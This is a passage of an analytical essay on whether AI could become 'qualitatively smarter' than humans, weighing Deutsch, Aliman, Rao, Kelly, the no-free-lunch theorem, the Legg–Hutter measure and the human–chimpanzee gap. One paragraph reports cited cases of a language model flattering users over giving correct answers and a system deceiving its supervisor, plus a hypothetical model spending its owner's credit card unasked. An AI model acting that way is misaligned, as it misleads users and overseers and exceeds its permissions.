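This claim is hard to reconcile with the universality argument. Brains create explanations, so on Deutsch's view some program could do so too. Aliman has to deny that, and Aliman's *Condensation of Algorithmic Supremacy Claims* suggests that even a quantum computer would not be enough. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 conference paper, in which Aliman and colleagues thought it possible to explain creativity as the work of a brain that makes predictions. On that account, a goal narrows the options, and an insight feels sudden because the work behind it was unconscious. It is not obvious why a program couldn't do the same. People who reject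 Type III AI can rely on Deutsch's computational argument or on Aliman's later claim, but not on both.

Aliman draws some of her support from other researchers. Her *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era* lists sixteen impossibility statements from fields including biology, physics and mathematics, and argues that nobody has yet refuted any of them. The list is weaker than its length suggests, because three of the statements concern only present-day AI, two concern consciousness, and the last two come from her own work. Another comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that ordinary computers cannot understand. His best-known argument is that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, mathematicians can see the truth of a statement that the rules cannot prove. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and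 people have no infallible way of knowing that.

Aliman also shifts the burden of proof in *Condensation*. She suggests starting from the explanation that human creativity is non-algorithmic and leaving opponents to refute it with a better one. She holds that no experiment could refute it without a new explanation, and she would test any candidate machine against human civilisation as a whole. But her starting point is open to the same objection that she and Deutsch's followers make to Type III. She calls the creative process "self-recreatable self-re-creativity", and it covers everything from quantum fluctuations and star systems to language and science. She does not say how it works, or why brain cells should have it and computer chips should lack it, so her account could easily be varied to include chips.

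She draws two analogies from quantum physics. One is that no algorithm produces the outcome of a quantum measurement, so creating a theory might be a more general event of the same kind. But engineers can already connect a quantum random-number generator to a computer, and nobody expects this to produce theories. So if explaining needs something non-algorithmic, it must be something other than randomness.

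Aliman's *Epistemic Zeno-Effect* draws the other analogy, to the quantum Zeno effect, in which physicists keep a system from changing by measuring it very often. Halving the interval between measurements cuts the chance of a change during each interval to about a quarter but doubles the number of intervals, so the total chance of a change roughly halves. Aliman proposes that, similarly, faster processing would give no advantage to a mind that samples the universe in search of a new theory of the whole, and might even hold it back. But a mind can think faster without measuring more often. Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse after years of calculation, using positions that Tycho Brahe had already recorded. If he had calculated faster, he would have finished sooner without needing any more measurements of Mars.

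Aliman and Kester draw a more relevant comparison with perpetual motion in *Science in the Age of Algorithmic Chrysopoeia?* They object to companies choosing their own definitions of general intelligence, since nobody would let a company redefine the perpetual motion machine to suit its product. They also warn that if beating humans at a single task were enough, a pocket calculator would count as superintelligent. Both objections are fair, but physicists reject perpetual motion because it breaks well-tested laws of thermodynamics, and Aliman and Kester have no comparable law about intelligence.

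"Chrysopoeia" in Aliman and Kester's title means making gold, and this second comparison rather helps the other side. Alchemists failed because they used chemistry, which cannot change atomic nuclei. Aliman and Kester mention that physicists can now make gold from bismuth, though at prohibitive cost, and they infer that doing it reliably is impossible. By Deutsch's rule it is only expensive, and the alchemists were attempting something possible that nobody yet understood.

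Aliman's thesis that no civilisation can reliably build its own superior rests on a postulate she calls the impossibility of "ignorance-based construction". The idea that people cannot reliably design what they do not understand is appealing, but it conflates not knowing how to do a task with not knowing how to build a system that can learn it. AlphaGo's programmers could not have said how to beat a world champion at Go, but they knew how to build a system that would learn to do so. Aliman could reply that Go has fixed rules and that new theories don't come from within fixed rules. That may be so, but her conclusion would then depend on the special nature of theories and have little to do with the builders' ignorance.

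### Rao's charge that the traits are ill-defined

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao objects to terms such as "general intelligence", "sentience" and "intentionality". He calls them pseudo-traits because people use them so loosely that claims about them are too vague even to be wrong. He thinks adding "super" makes the problem worse. People see that a person can think two moves ahead and a program thirty, so they imagine a "superintelligent" being further along the same line. Rao answers that a printed bus schedule arguably thinks a thousand moves ahead. He compares the inference to arguing that ghosts must exist because matter ranges from solid objects to thin vapour.

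A bus schedule can't adjust when a road closes, so nobody calls it intelligent. The example shows that a single number is a poor measure of intelligence, though a better measure may exist. It also weakens one common argument for Type III AI, which is that a rising line on a chart will lead to a new kind of mind if it is extended far enough.

Rao also requires that there be "something it is like" to be the system, the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for having experiences. He doubts that a model trained on internet text could meet this requirement, since it has no body and no position in the world, but he allows that a robot might. In the discussion below the essay, he says that even for a robot, extra computing power would not produce beings as far beyond us as we are beyond viruses.

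A reply on LessWrong, *responding to beyond hyperanthropomorphism*, argues that researchers worry about what AI models do, and that this worry doesn't depend on whether the models have experiences. It cites examples gathered by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, including a language model that tailored its answers to what it had been told about the user instead of giving the correct answer, and a system in a toy environment that tried to deceive its human supervisor. It also discusses whether a model that learns of a colleague's death could go online and order flowers for the family with its owner's credit card. We could find out by watching the model, without first deciding whether it feels anything.

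The reply is convincing that AI could be dangerous. If Rao is right that a capable AI needs a body, engineers can give it one. But the reply gives little support to the idea that Type III AI is possible, because a system no smarter than a person could do everything the reply describes. Someone can accept the whole reply and still agree with Rao that "smarter in kind" has no clear meaning.

Rao concedes that the pseudo-traits may point to something real, and compares them to dark matter. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, but they have good reason to use the term because the outer stars of galaxies orbit too fast to be held in place by the gravity of the matter we can see. To justify Type III AI in the same way, people who believe in it would need to name an observation that it explains.

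### Abilities that came before their explanations

Human minds existed long before anyone could explain them. Evolution produced them without understanding anything or even having a goal, as Aliman and colleagues point out.

A follower of Deutsch can answer that we have a good explanation of evolution. Organisms vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, which explains how new abilities arise even when we cannot explain a particular one. This is a good answer, but it applies equally well to AI. Engineers can explain how training adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors, even though they understand little of how the finished network works. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, deep learning gives its users little understanding of the models they make.

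Researchers sometimes work out how an AI system does something only after it has learned to do it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it turned the numbers into angles and combined those, a method nobody had programmed into it.

So the third premise is too strong if it requires an account of how a Type III AI would think. A good explanation of how some process would produce one would be enough. Evolution and training don't yet provide that explanation. They show that a process can produce a kind of mind that nobody designed, but not that a kind beyond ours is possible. More selection or training might only produce better versions of the minds we already have.

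The history of our species also shows how much Aliman concedes with the word "reliably". Humans descended from less intelligent ancestors. She can fairly call this process unreliable, since it happened in one line of descent among millions, but it only had to succeed once to produce humans.

### Impossible, unexplained, or not worth assuming

People who use the unexplained-entity argument sometimes conflate three conclusions that need quite different support. To show that a Type III AI is impossible, they would need a law that forbids it or a proof that the idea makes no sense, because a missing explanation doesn't establish impossibility. The available candidates for such a law or proof are Aliman's postulates and Deutsch's conjecture that humans can understand anything explicable.

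Deutsch's followers can say that nobody has a theory of qualitatively smarter minds today, but by their own principles they cannot predict that nobody ever will. Popper held that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge, and Deutsch agrees that no good explanation can predict events that depend heavily on knowledge nobody has yet created. A theory of qualitatively smarter minds would be such knowledge.

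It is much safer to conclude that a Type III AI is not yet explained, at least on the comprehension reading. This conclusion is doubtful on the practical reading, because better methods and greater efficiency already give some idea of what the AI's lead would consist of.

Whether to assume a Type III AI is a practical question, and the answer can depend on the purpose. A textbook on intelligence can leave out an entity that explains nothing, but someone choosing precautions also has to ask how likely the entity is and how much harm being wrong could do. In 1847 the Viennese doctor Ignaz Semmelweis had colleagues wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining women in labour, decades before doctors accepted that germs cause disease. He was right to act without a good explanation, but he had death counts as evidence. The evidence offered for a mind whose thoughts we could never follow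 has so far been mostly analogies, such as CeSIA's comparison of humans to ants.

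## Whether "qualitatively smarter" can be defined and measured

If intelligence were a single quantity like temperature, researchers could look for a point on the scale where a new kind of mind begins, just as water boils at 100 °C. Many critics of superintelligence deny that such a scale exists. They think we can compare how smart an AI and a person are only on particular tasks.

### One ladder or many dimensions

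The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He points out that we have no scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly compares ranking minds to the old "ladder" of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and humans at the top. He calls the ladder unscientific because every living species has been evolving for equally long.

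He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. He expects AI systems to exceed us in many dimensions but doesn't expect any one system to do everything better than we do.

"Smarter" can mean something without a complete ranking of minds, though Kelly is right that a list of abilities doesn't by itself produce one. Suppose mind A scores 9, 8 and 7 at mathematics, engineering and persuasion, while mind B scores 5, 6 and 4. A is ahead however much weight we give each ability. If A scored only 3 at persuasion, B would be ahead for anyone who cared enough about persuasion. Comparing minds this way gives what mathematicians call a partial order, which ranks some pairs and can leave others unranked.

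In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that anyone who wants a single score for intelligence has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different score. Using human abilities as the standard doesn't solve this, since humans are poor at many things that other creatures do well. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence assume a single scale on which to measure the growth.

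Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing minds as familiar or strange. A familiar intelligence thinks as we do. A strange one combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would make, sometimes within the same subject. Their main example is image classifiers, which can confidently mislabel a picture that has been altered too slightly for people to notice. Critics took such errors as proof that the classifiers understood nothing, but later experiments suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to the optical illusions that fool people.

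They conclude that superintelligence across virtually all tasks is unlikely, because we will probably keep some advantages for as long as our brains and AI systems are built differently. This conclusion is weaker than the rest of their case. A difference in design explains why our abilities won't exactly match those of AI systems, but it doesn't guarantee that we will stay ahead at anything important. Horses are still better than cars on a narrow mountain path, for example, but cars have replaced them in most of their work.

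*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces many disputes about AI to a disagreement between intelligence realists and pluralists. Realists believe in one universal capacity that all minds have to some degree, while pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to a particular creature and its surroundings. Desert ants, for example, find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, which works well on featureless sand but would work terribly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist would say that "planning a path" is our description and that the ant has a different problem.

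Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism can make the word "intelligent" nearly uninformative. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligent, then so does nearly every surviving species. They also allow for mixed positions. For example, a researcher might believe in one underlying capacity but still test each ability separately, because nobody has a good universal test.

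Each view supports only half of the phrase "smarter in kind". Realists can say that one mind is smarter than another, but they struggle to say how it could differ in kind, since on their view all minds have more or less of the same thing. Pluralists accept that minds differ in kind but won't call one smarter than another. Some of them think that very different minds may be unable to understand each other.

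### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical proof seems to support Kelly's claim about trade-offs. Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Here, an algorithm is any rule for choosing where to look next based on what has been found so far. The comparison counts only looks at new places.

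For example, suppose three boxes, A, B and C, each contain a 0 or a 1, and the goal is to find a 1 in as few looks as possible. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. One searcher opens them in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, B, A.

| Contents of A, B, C | Looks needed in order A, B, C | Looks needed in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no 1 to find | no 1 to find |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
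| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we count the case where no box holds a 1 as three looks, each searcher needs 14 looks in total, or 1.75 on average. Starting with C saves a total of three looks in the second and fourth rows and loses three in the fifth and seventh. A cleverer searcher, who chose the next box after seeing what was in the first, would do no better. Whatever the opened boxes contain, each unopened box holds a 1 in half of the remaining possibilities, so seeing their contents doesn't help the searcher choose which box to open next.

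The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses the No Free Lunch theorem to argue against superintelligence in an essay on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. He admits that the theorem treats every conceivable problem alike, however unlikely, so he proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" covering evolution, learning and engineering. He imagines a "superorganism" fitter than every other organism in that organism's own environment. It would have to withstand more heat than deep-sea vent bacteria, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that nobody could build such a creature, even though we can define it. He thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination.

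Hoel first published the essay in 2017. In a later note, he concedes that single systems now do very well at many tasks, and he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

The comparison sets too high a standard for a superintelligence. Hoel's superorganism has to beat every specialist at its own specialty, but a superintelligence has to beat only humans, who are not the best possible at most things. A reader commenting on the essay makes a similar point, that no theorem stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only when a mind is already as good as it can be, and humans may be far from that. The reader adds that machines can go much faster than people even though the speed of light limits them. Kelly suggests that human intelligence might already be at the maximum.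 He could be right, but the existence of a limit is no reason to think we are near it.

The theorem is also weak as an argument about our world because the problems we meet are not a random draw from all possible ones. If whoever fills the boxes always puts a 1 in C, the searcher who starts there needs one look every time, while the other still needs 1.75 on average. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a set of problems to favour no algorithm. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and rearranging the contents of the boxes must always produce a problem that is also in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets we could make from the eight rows of the table, only 15 pass the second test. With four boxes, only 31 of 65,535 pass. Igel and Toussaint think the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to pass.

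Most possible problems have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in a million strings of 1,000 binary digits can be produced by a program shorter than 980 digits. An average over all possible problems is therefore mostly an average over noise, which no mind could predict. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real-world problems share much structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the No Free Lunch theorem absurd for real situations and points out that it would make any general intelligence futile. If the theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people learning better than chance.

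David Wolpert, who co-wrote the original proof, warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) against dismissing it too quickly, because knowing that the world is not uniform doesn't tell us which algorithm to use. The three boxes show this, since someone who always put a 1 in A would favour the other searcher. Wolpert applies the point to science. Scientists prefer the theory that best predicts new data, but averaged over all conceivable worlds, choosing the theory that predicts worst would work just as well. The usual practice therefore depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has written down precisely.

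People have relied on that assumption very successfully, and an AI could too. So the theorem doesn't rule out a mind far better than ours in this world. It does show that no mind could be better in every conceivable world, and that "smarter" always means smarter at some range of problems.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

A definition of intelligence can avoid the theorem by giving some problems more weight than others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do this. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula:

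Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game. It determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
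- **V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so it measures how complex the environment is.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Σ** means that we add up the weighted rewards over every environment in E.
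- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Improving an agent's reward by a thousandth of the maximum in the simpler environment therefore adds about as much to its score as going from total failure to perfection in the more complex one.

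Legg and Hutter show that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and the chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low because it plays only chess. A program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher than either, and higher still if it remembers more than one step back. Planning also raises an agent's score. In a playground game, an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, nothing for climbing it and a large reward for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb.

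Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would fall on the scale. They suggest we might not score especially high compared with some learning programs, because our brains are specialised for the information our senses provide.

The measure separates intelligence from speed in at least one respect. The environment waits for each move, so running the same agent on faster chips doesn't change its score. Scores differ only when agents make different choices. But extra thinking time could lead to better choices, so a person allowed a century per move might score higher than the same person allowed a minute.

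#### A ceiling that no computer reaches

AIXI, an idealised agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, partly because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less. They show that no computable agent reaches the maximum score but that some come arbitrarily close. An agent can do this by memorising what AIXI would do for the first *n* moves. Since later rewards count for less and less, a large enough *n* brings the agent's score within any chosen distance of the maximum.

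It follows that for every agent a computer could run, some other computable agent scores higher. If human brains are computers, as Deutsch believes, then neither humans nor any AI we could build is at the top of this scale. This counts against the idea that nothing could outperform us, but only modestly, because the better agent's lead might be tiny or might come entirely from simple games that nobody cares about.

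The proof also shows that a high score doesn't require understanding. The agent in it only follows a list, although somebody would need AIXI's answers to write the list. Legg and Hutter accept this, saying that they don't care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, and that understanding matters only if it improves performance. Deutsch's followers care about explanations, so they could accept that an AI had a much higher score and still deny that it was smarter in kind.

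#### No line between degree and kind

Every agent's score is a number between 0 and 1, and nothing in the formula makes 0.7 a different kind of intelligence from 0.6. A gap in the scores wouldn't necessarily separate ordinary minds from qualitatively smarter ones, because the choice of weights can create one. Leike and Hutter construct such a gap by giving 99.9 percent of the weight to an environment where one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings none. If only those two actions are available, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. Two agents that are identical except for their first move could therefore fall on opposite sides of the gap.

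The weights cause a more general problem, because the length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, just as a recipe can be shorter in one language than in another. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer was simple. But Leike and Hutter prove that, with a badly chosen reference computer, AIXI can score close to the minimum and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They admit that the computers in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. This is a mathematical version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there will always be a Model Y.

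*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's Legg–Hutter score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This problem matters even more for Type III AI, because people who worry about it expect it to do things like discover new physics or outmanoeuvre governments, and any environment rich enough to include those tasks would need a very long description. An AI could therefore be vastly better than us at these tasks and have almost nothing added to its score.

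### What remains of "qualitatively smarter"

Without a single scale, we could still call an AI smarter than humans if it was better at everything, as long as "everything" doesn't include every possible environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is at least as good as another in all computable environments and better in some. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone can design an environment that rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. For example, an agent that does nothing will outperform a physicist in an environment that rewards inaction.

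Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it counts only domains "of interest", which can leave out remembering acorns and invented games that punish competence. People will disagree about what belongs on the list, but an AI that was better at every item on it would be smarter however the items were weighted. Kelly and Hoel give reasons to doubt that one system will do this, though neither shows that it is impossible. Even if one did, its lead might come from speed alone.

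The discovery and comprehension readings don't need a list or a scale, because each can be applied to a single result or explanation. An AI with an explanation that no human could learn would count as qualitatively smarter in that subject, whatever its overall score, even if it were worse than a child at tying shoelaces. So Kelly's objection doesn't apply to these readings. His list of possible future minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose logic we can't understand.

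On the comprehension reading, a system is not qualitatively smarter than us just because it is strange. People cannot see the patterns that make an image classifier mislabel a picture, but researchers can find them by experiment and explain to anyone what the program is doing. We also cannot see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to a flower, yet we understand them.

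## How a system could come to be qualitatively smarter

A common argument that Type III AI is possible starts from the fact that humans are already qualitatively smarter than chimpanzees. No chimpanzee can follow a mathematical proof, yet the two species shared an ancestor six or seven million years ago. If an undirected process like evolution could produce that difference, engineers might be able to deliberately build a system that is qualitatively smarter than humans.

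How much this argument shows depends on what caused the gap. Researchers have variously credited stronger versions of abilities that apes also have, a single new ability, and knowledge that people accumulated and passed on.

### What separates humans from chimpanzees

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in having more information capacity, meaning how much information a brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit one special ability such as grammar or an understanding of other minds, because apes have a little of each.

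One example is a bonobo that learned to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. It could distinguish a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water, so it knew that word order matters. But it struggled with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which require the listener to keep two objects in mind. Over nine months of testing, its utterances stayed at an average of about 1.15 units of meaning, while those of a child with similar training grew from 1.9 to 3.2.

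Humans also learn faster at tasks where no special ability seems to help. In one task, an animal finds food by tipping over the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to get this right 90 percent of the time and chimpanzees took 2,208, but six-year-old children needed 96.

Cantlon and Piantadosi use simple patterns to explain how a difference in amount could become a difference in kind. An animal that can remember only three items will never notice the repetition in ABAB, because the repetition is not complete until the fourth item. In a computer model of rule learning, they found that sequences shorter than four or five items generally have no description shorter than the sequence itself. Even an ideal learner with so little memory could only memorize what it saw. A slightly larger memory lets the learner find rules and apply them to new cases.

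Their account is also biologically plausible, since evolution can add neurons to the cortex by prolonging the period before birth in which they form. But some of the extra tissue may do different work. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on monkeys and humans, also describes a continuum of abilities but reports some reorganization. In rhesus monkeys, working memory, which holds information while we use it, seems to take up most of the side of the prefrontal cortex. In humans it has shifted towards the back of that area, which may have made room for more abstract thinking.

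Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, doubts that brain size explains the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports his argument that evolution can change brain size quickly, so if a bigger brain were enough, getting from chimpanzees to humans would have taken much less time. Yudkowsky concludes that our ancestors also needed better mental algorithms. This is reasonable but not decisive, because a big brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth dangerous, which could also have slowed its growth.

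According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes more from people sharing information in communities and across generations than from any individual's innate intelligence. A person who grew up alone on an island, for example, would not invent algebra.

Archaeology gives this view some support. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that sequences of signs made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe could encode about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing. So people probably had the mental capacity for something like writing about 35,000 years before anyone wrote, and most of what changed in between was culture.

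But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes that get plenty of teaching still don't learn what a child learns. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that learning by watching others is especially demanding, since the learner can't choose the pace. Most likely, greater capacity let humans learn a great deal from one another, and culture then produced much of the remaining difference between humans and apes.

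### Whether there could be another step

Deutsch claims that other minds could exceed ours only in speed and memory. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, this is much less reassuring than it sounds, because chimpanzees would differ from us in little besides capacity, and we still can't teach them algebra. Deutsch avoids this problem only by attributing the difference to the brain's program instead of its capacity, so which of these separates us from apes matters to the dispute about AI.

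However, the capacity account doesn't show that another threshold exists. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a theorem that computers with more memory, relative to the size of the problem, can solve problems that computers with less cannot, and this hierarchy has no highest level. But the theorem counts all of a computer's memory, and a notebook gives a person far more memory. A mind that could hold forty items at once would spot patterns that we can't see at a glance, though we might still find them on paper.

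If a single new ability made the difference, the case for a further step is weaker, because one jump shows that jumps can happen but not how many there are. Deutsch's followers, for example, believe in one such jump, to the ability to explain things, and hold that nothing lies beyond it.

If culture made most of the difference, an AI could start with ours, since people have written so much of it down. It might then add to it too fast for us to keep up. This would put it ahead of us on the practical reading, but would not by itself make its ideas impossible for us to understand.

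A better argument than the comparison with chimpanzees is that human intelligence stopped where it did for reasons that have little to do with thinking. Sotala lists several, including the width of the birth canal, neurons' energy use and slow signals, and the growing share of the brain that wiring takes up as brains get larger. *Evolution of the human brain* warns against inferring from the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons that its abilities are almost unlimited. Extra intelligence is unlikely to stop being useful at exactly the point where the birth canal limits head size.

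Within the human range, greater ability seems to keep leading to greater achievement. Sotala cites a study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young Americans over several decades. About 1 percent of the general population earns a patent. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter had earned one, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter. Among those selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19 percent had. Talented children also get more encouragement and better schooling, so ability may not explain all of the difference, and none of the people in the study was qualitatively smarter than other humans.

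### How many variables people can handle at once

If humans can't understand something, it may be because they can't consider enough of it at once. Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and three colleagues tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They showed 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of made-up data with incomplete descriptions, and asked them to complete each description to match its graph.

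One topic was cake. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, that difference between the flavours might be larger for cakes with icing. Each further variable adds another dependency, and the participants had to consider all of them together to choose the right words.

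Each variable had two values, so a two-way interaction needed four bars, a three-way eight, and a four-way sixteen. The extra bars alone might have made the problems harder. To rule this out, Halford and his colleagues compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also had eight bars in total. They compared four-way and three-way problems the same way.

Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford reports that people working on the four-way problems made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

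The participants were used to reading this kind of data, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result, but the experiment was small and used only one type of problem. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a dispute between Nelson Cowan, who estimates that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind, and Juan Pascual-Leone, who thinks the number is closer to seven if we also count the mental steps people carry out. Either number is small. Four two-valued variables have 16 combinations and seven have 128, but twenty have more than a million.

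Mathematicians can't picture five-dimensional spaces, but they regularly prove theorems about them by writing each point as five numbers and doing algebra. They can work out what would happen in a five-dimensional world this way, so Halford goes too far when he concludes that we couldn't understand one.

### What paper and software can and can't do

The mathematicians' trick is an example of a more general reply, that people can get round the limit by using tools. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes two ways to do this. Segmenting means doing a task in stages and keeping the intermediate results, and chunking means putting several things under one label, as we do when we call two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom "water".

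Segmenting can be very effective. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which almost nobody can follow on first hearing. With a pencil, a reader can work out in less than a minute that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. An ordinary statistics program can even detect a five-way interaction that no participant in Halford's experiment could reliably describe.

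The counter-reply is that a person must still understand what is on the page, and can only do so in parts. A chunk is useful because it hides detail. Someone thinking about "water" isn't thinking about the angle between its bonds, and could miss a fact that depends both on that angle and on details hidden in ten other chunks. They can examine the chunks one at a time, but they can't keep the details of the others in mind while they do.

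This matters less when the parts have few connections. Sotala points out that no single person understands every detail of a modern airliner. People can still build one because the engine team needs to know only a few facts about the wing. Engineers divide up the design that way on purpose, but no one designed a living cell, and a complete explanation of how one works might not separate so neatly.

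On the comprehension reading, an AI could be qualitatively smarter than humans if some explanations can't be broken into parts that a human mind can grasp. Software could confirm the predictions of such an explanation without anyone seeing why they were true. Nobody has identified an explanation that is definitely like this, and doing so would be hard because it is difficult to distinguish an explanation we can never understand from one we haven't understood yet.

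### Larger working memory

Sotala divides expertise into recognizing patterns and using them in mental simulations, and he considers how an AI could do better than people at each.

He cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. In one of Klein's cases, a professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange rates. Less skilled experts named two of these factors and didn't simulate anything. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's claims about how ruthlessly it would close unproductive factories.

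An AI with a larger working memory could include the government's caution and hundreds of other factors in its model, account for how they affect one another, and correct the model when a prediction failed. People who consider many factors usually have to combine them by feel. Sotala quotes a forecaster who listed reasons for and against Saudi Arabia agreeing to cut oil production and concluded that the question "felt no-ish, 80%".

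Even a modest improvement might help a lot. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. They probably didn't consider vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions.

No amount of working memory would make everything predictable. Small errors in weather measurements, for example, grow over time, so forecasting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements. An AI would gain the most from more working memory in areas where many causes matter but small errors stay small.

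Engineers could not give a system more working memory just by installing more memory chips. Sotala explains that a simulated human brain running on a computer with twice the memory would not be able to keep twice as many things in mind. Differences in working memory between people may partly reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which has more to do with how the brain is organized than with how much memory is available. So even a difference in working memory may require a different program, and Deutsch's division between hardware and ideas is less clear than it seems.

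### Better pattern recognition

Experts often know what to do without deliberating. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size, and he felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

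A mind with better pattern recognition could have such hunches about far more situations. It could notice regularities that no person had seen, and so make sense of subjects that seem hopeless to us. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so things that seem unpredictable are sometimes only beyond our current ability to predict. Sotala also expects that an AI could learn from fewer examples than people need, much as a child prodigy reaches an adult standard after far less practice.

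Pattern recognition improves only with feedback. Chess masters and weather forecasters become skilled because they soon find out whether they were right. Experience helps stockbrokers and clinical psychologists much less, because their feedback is often slow or missing. An AI would have the same problem in subjects where the answer isn't known for decades, if ever, although it could learn from far more past cases than any person could read about.

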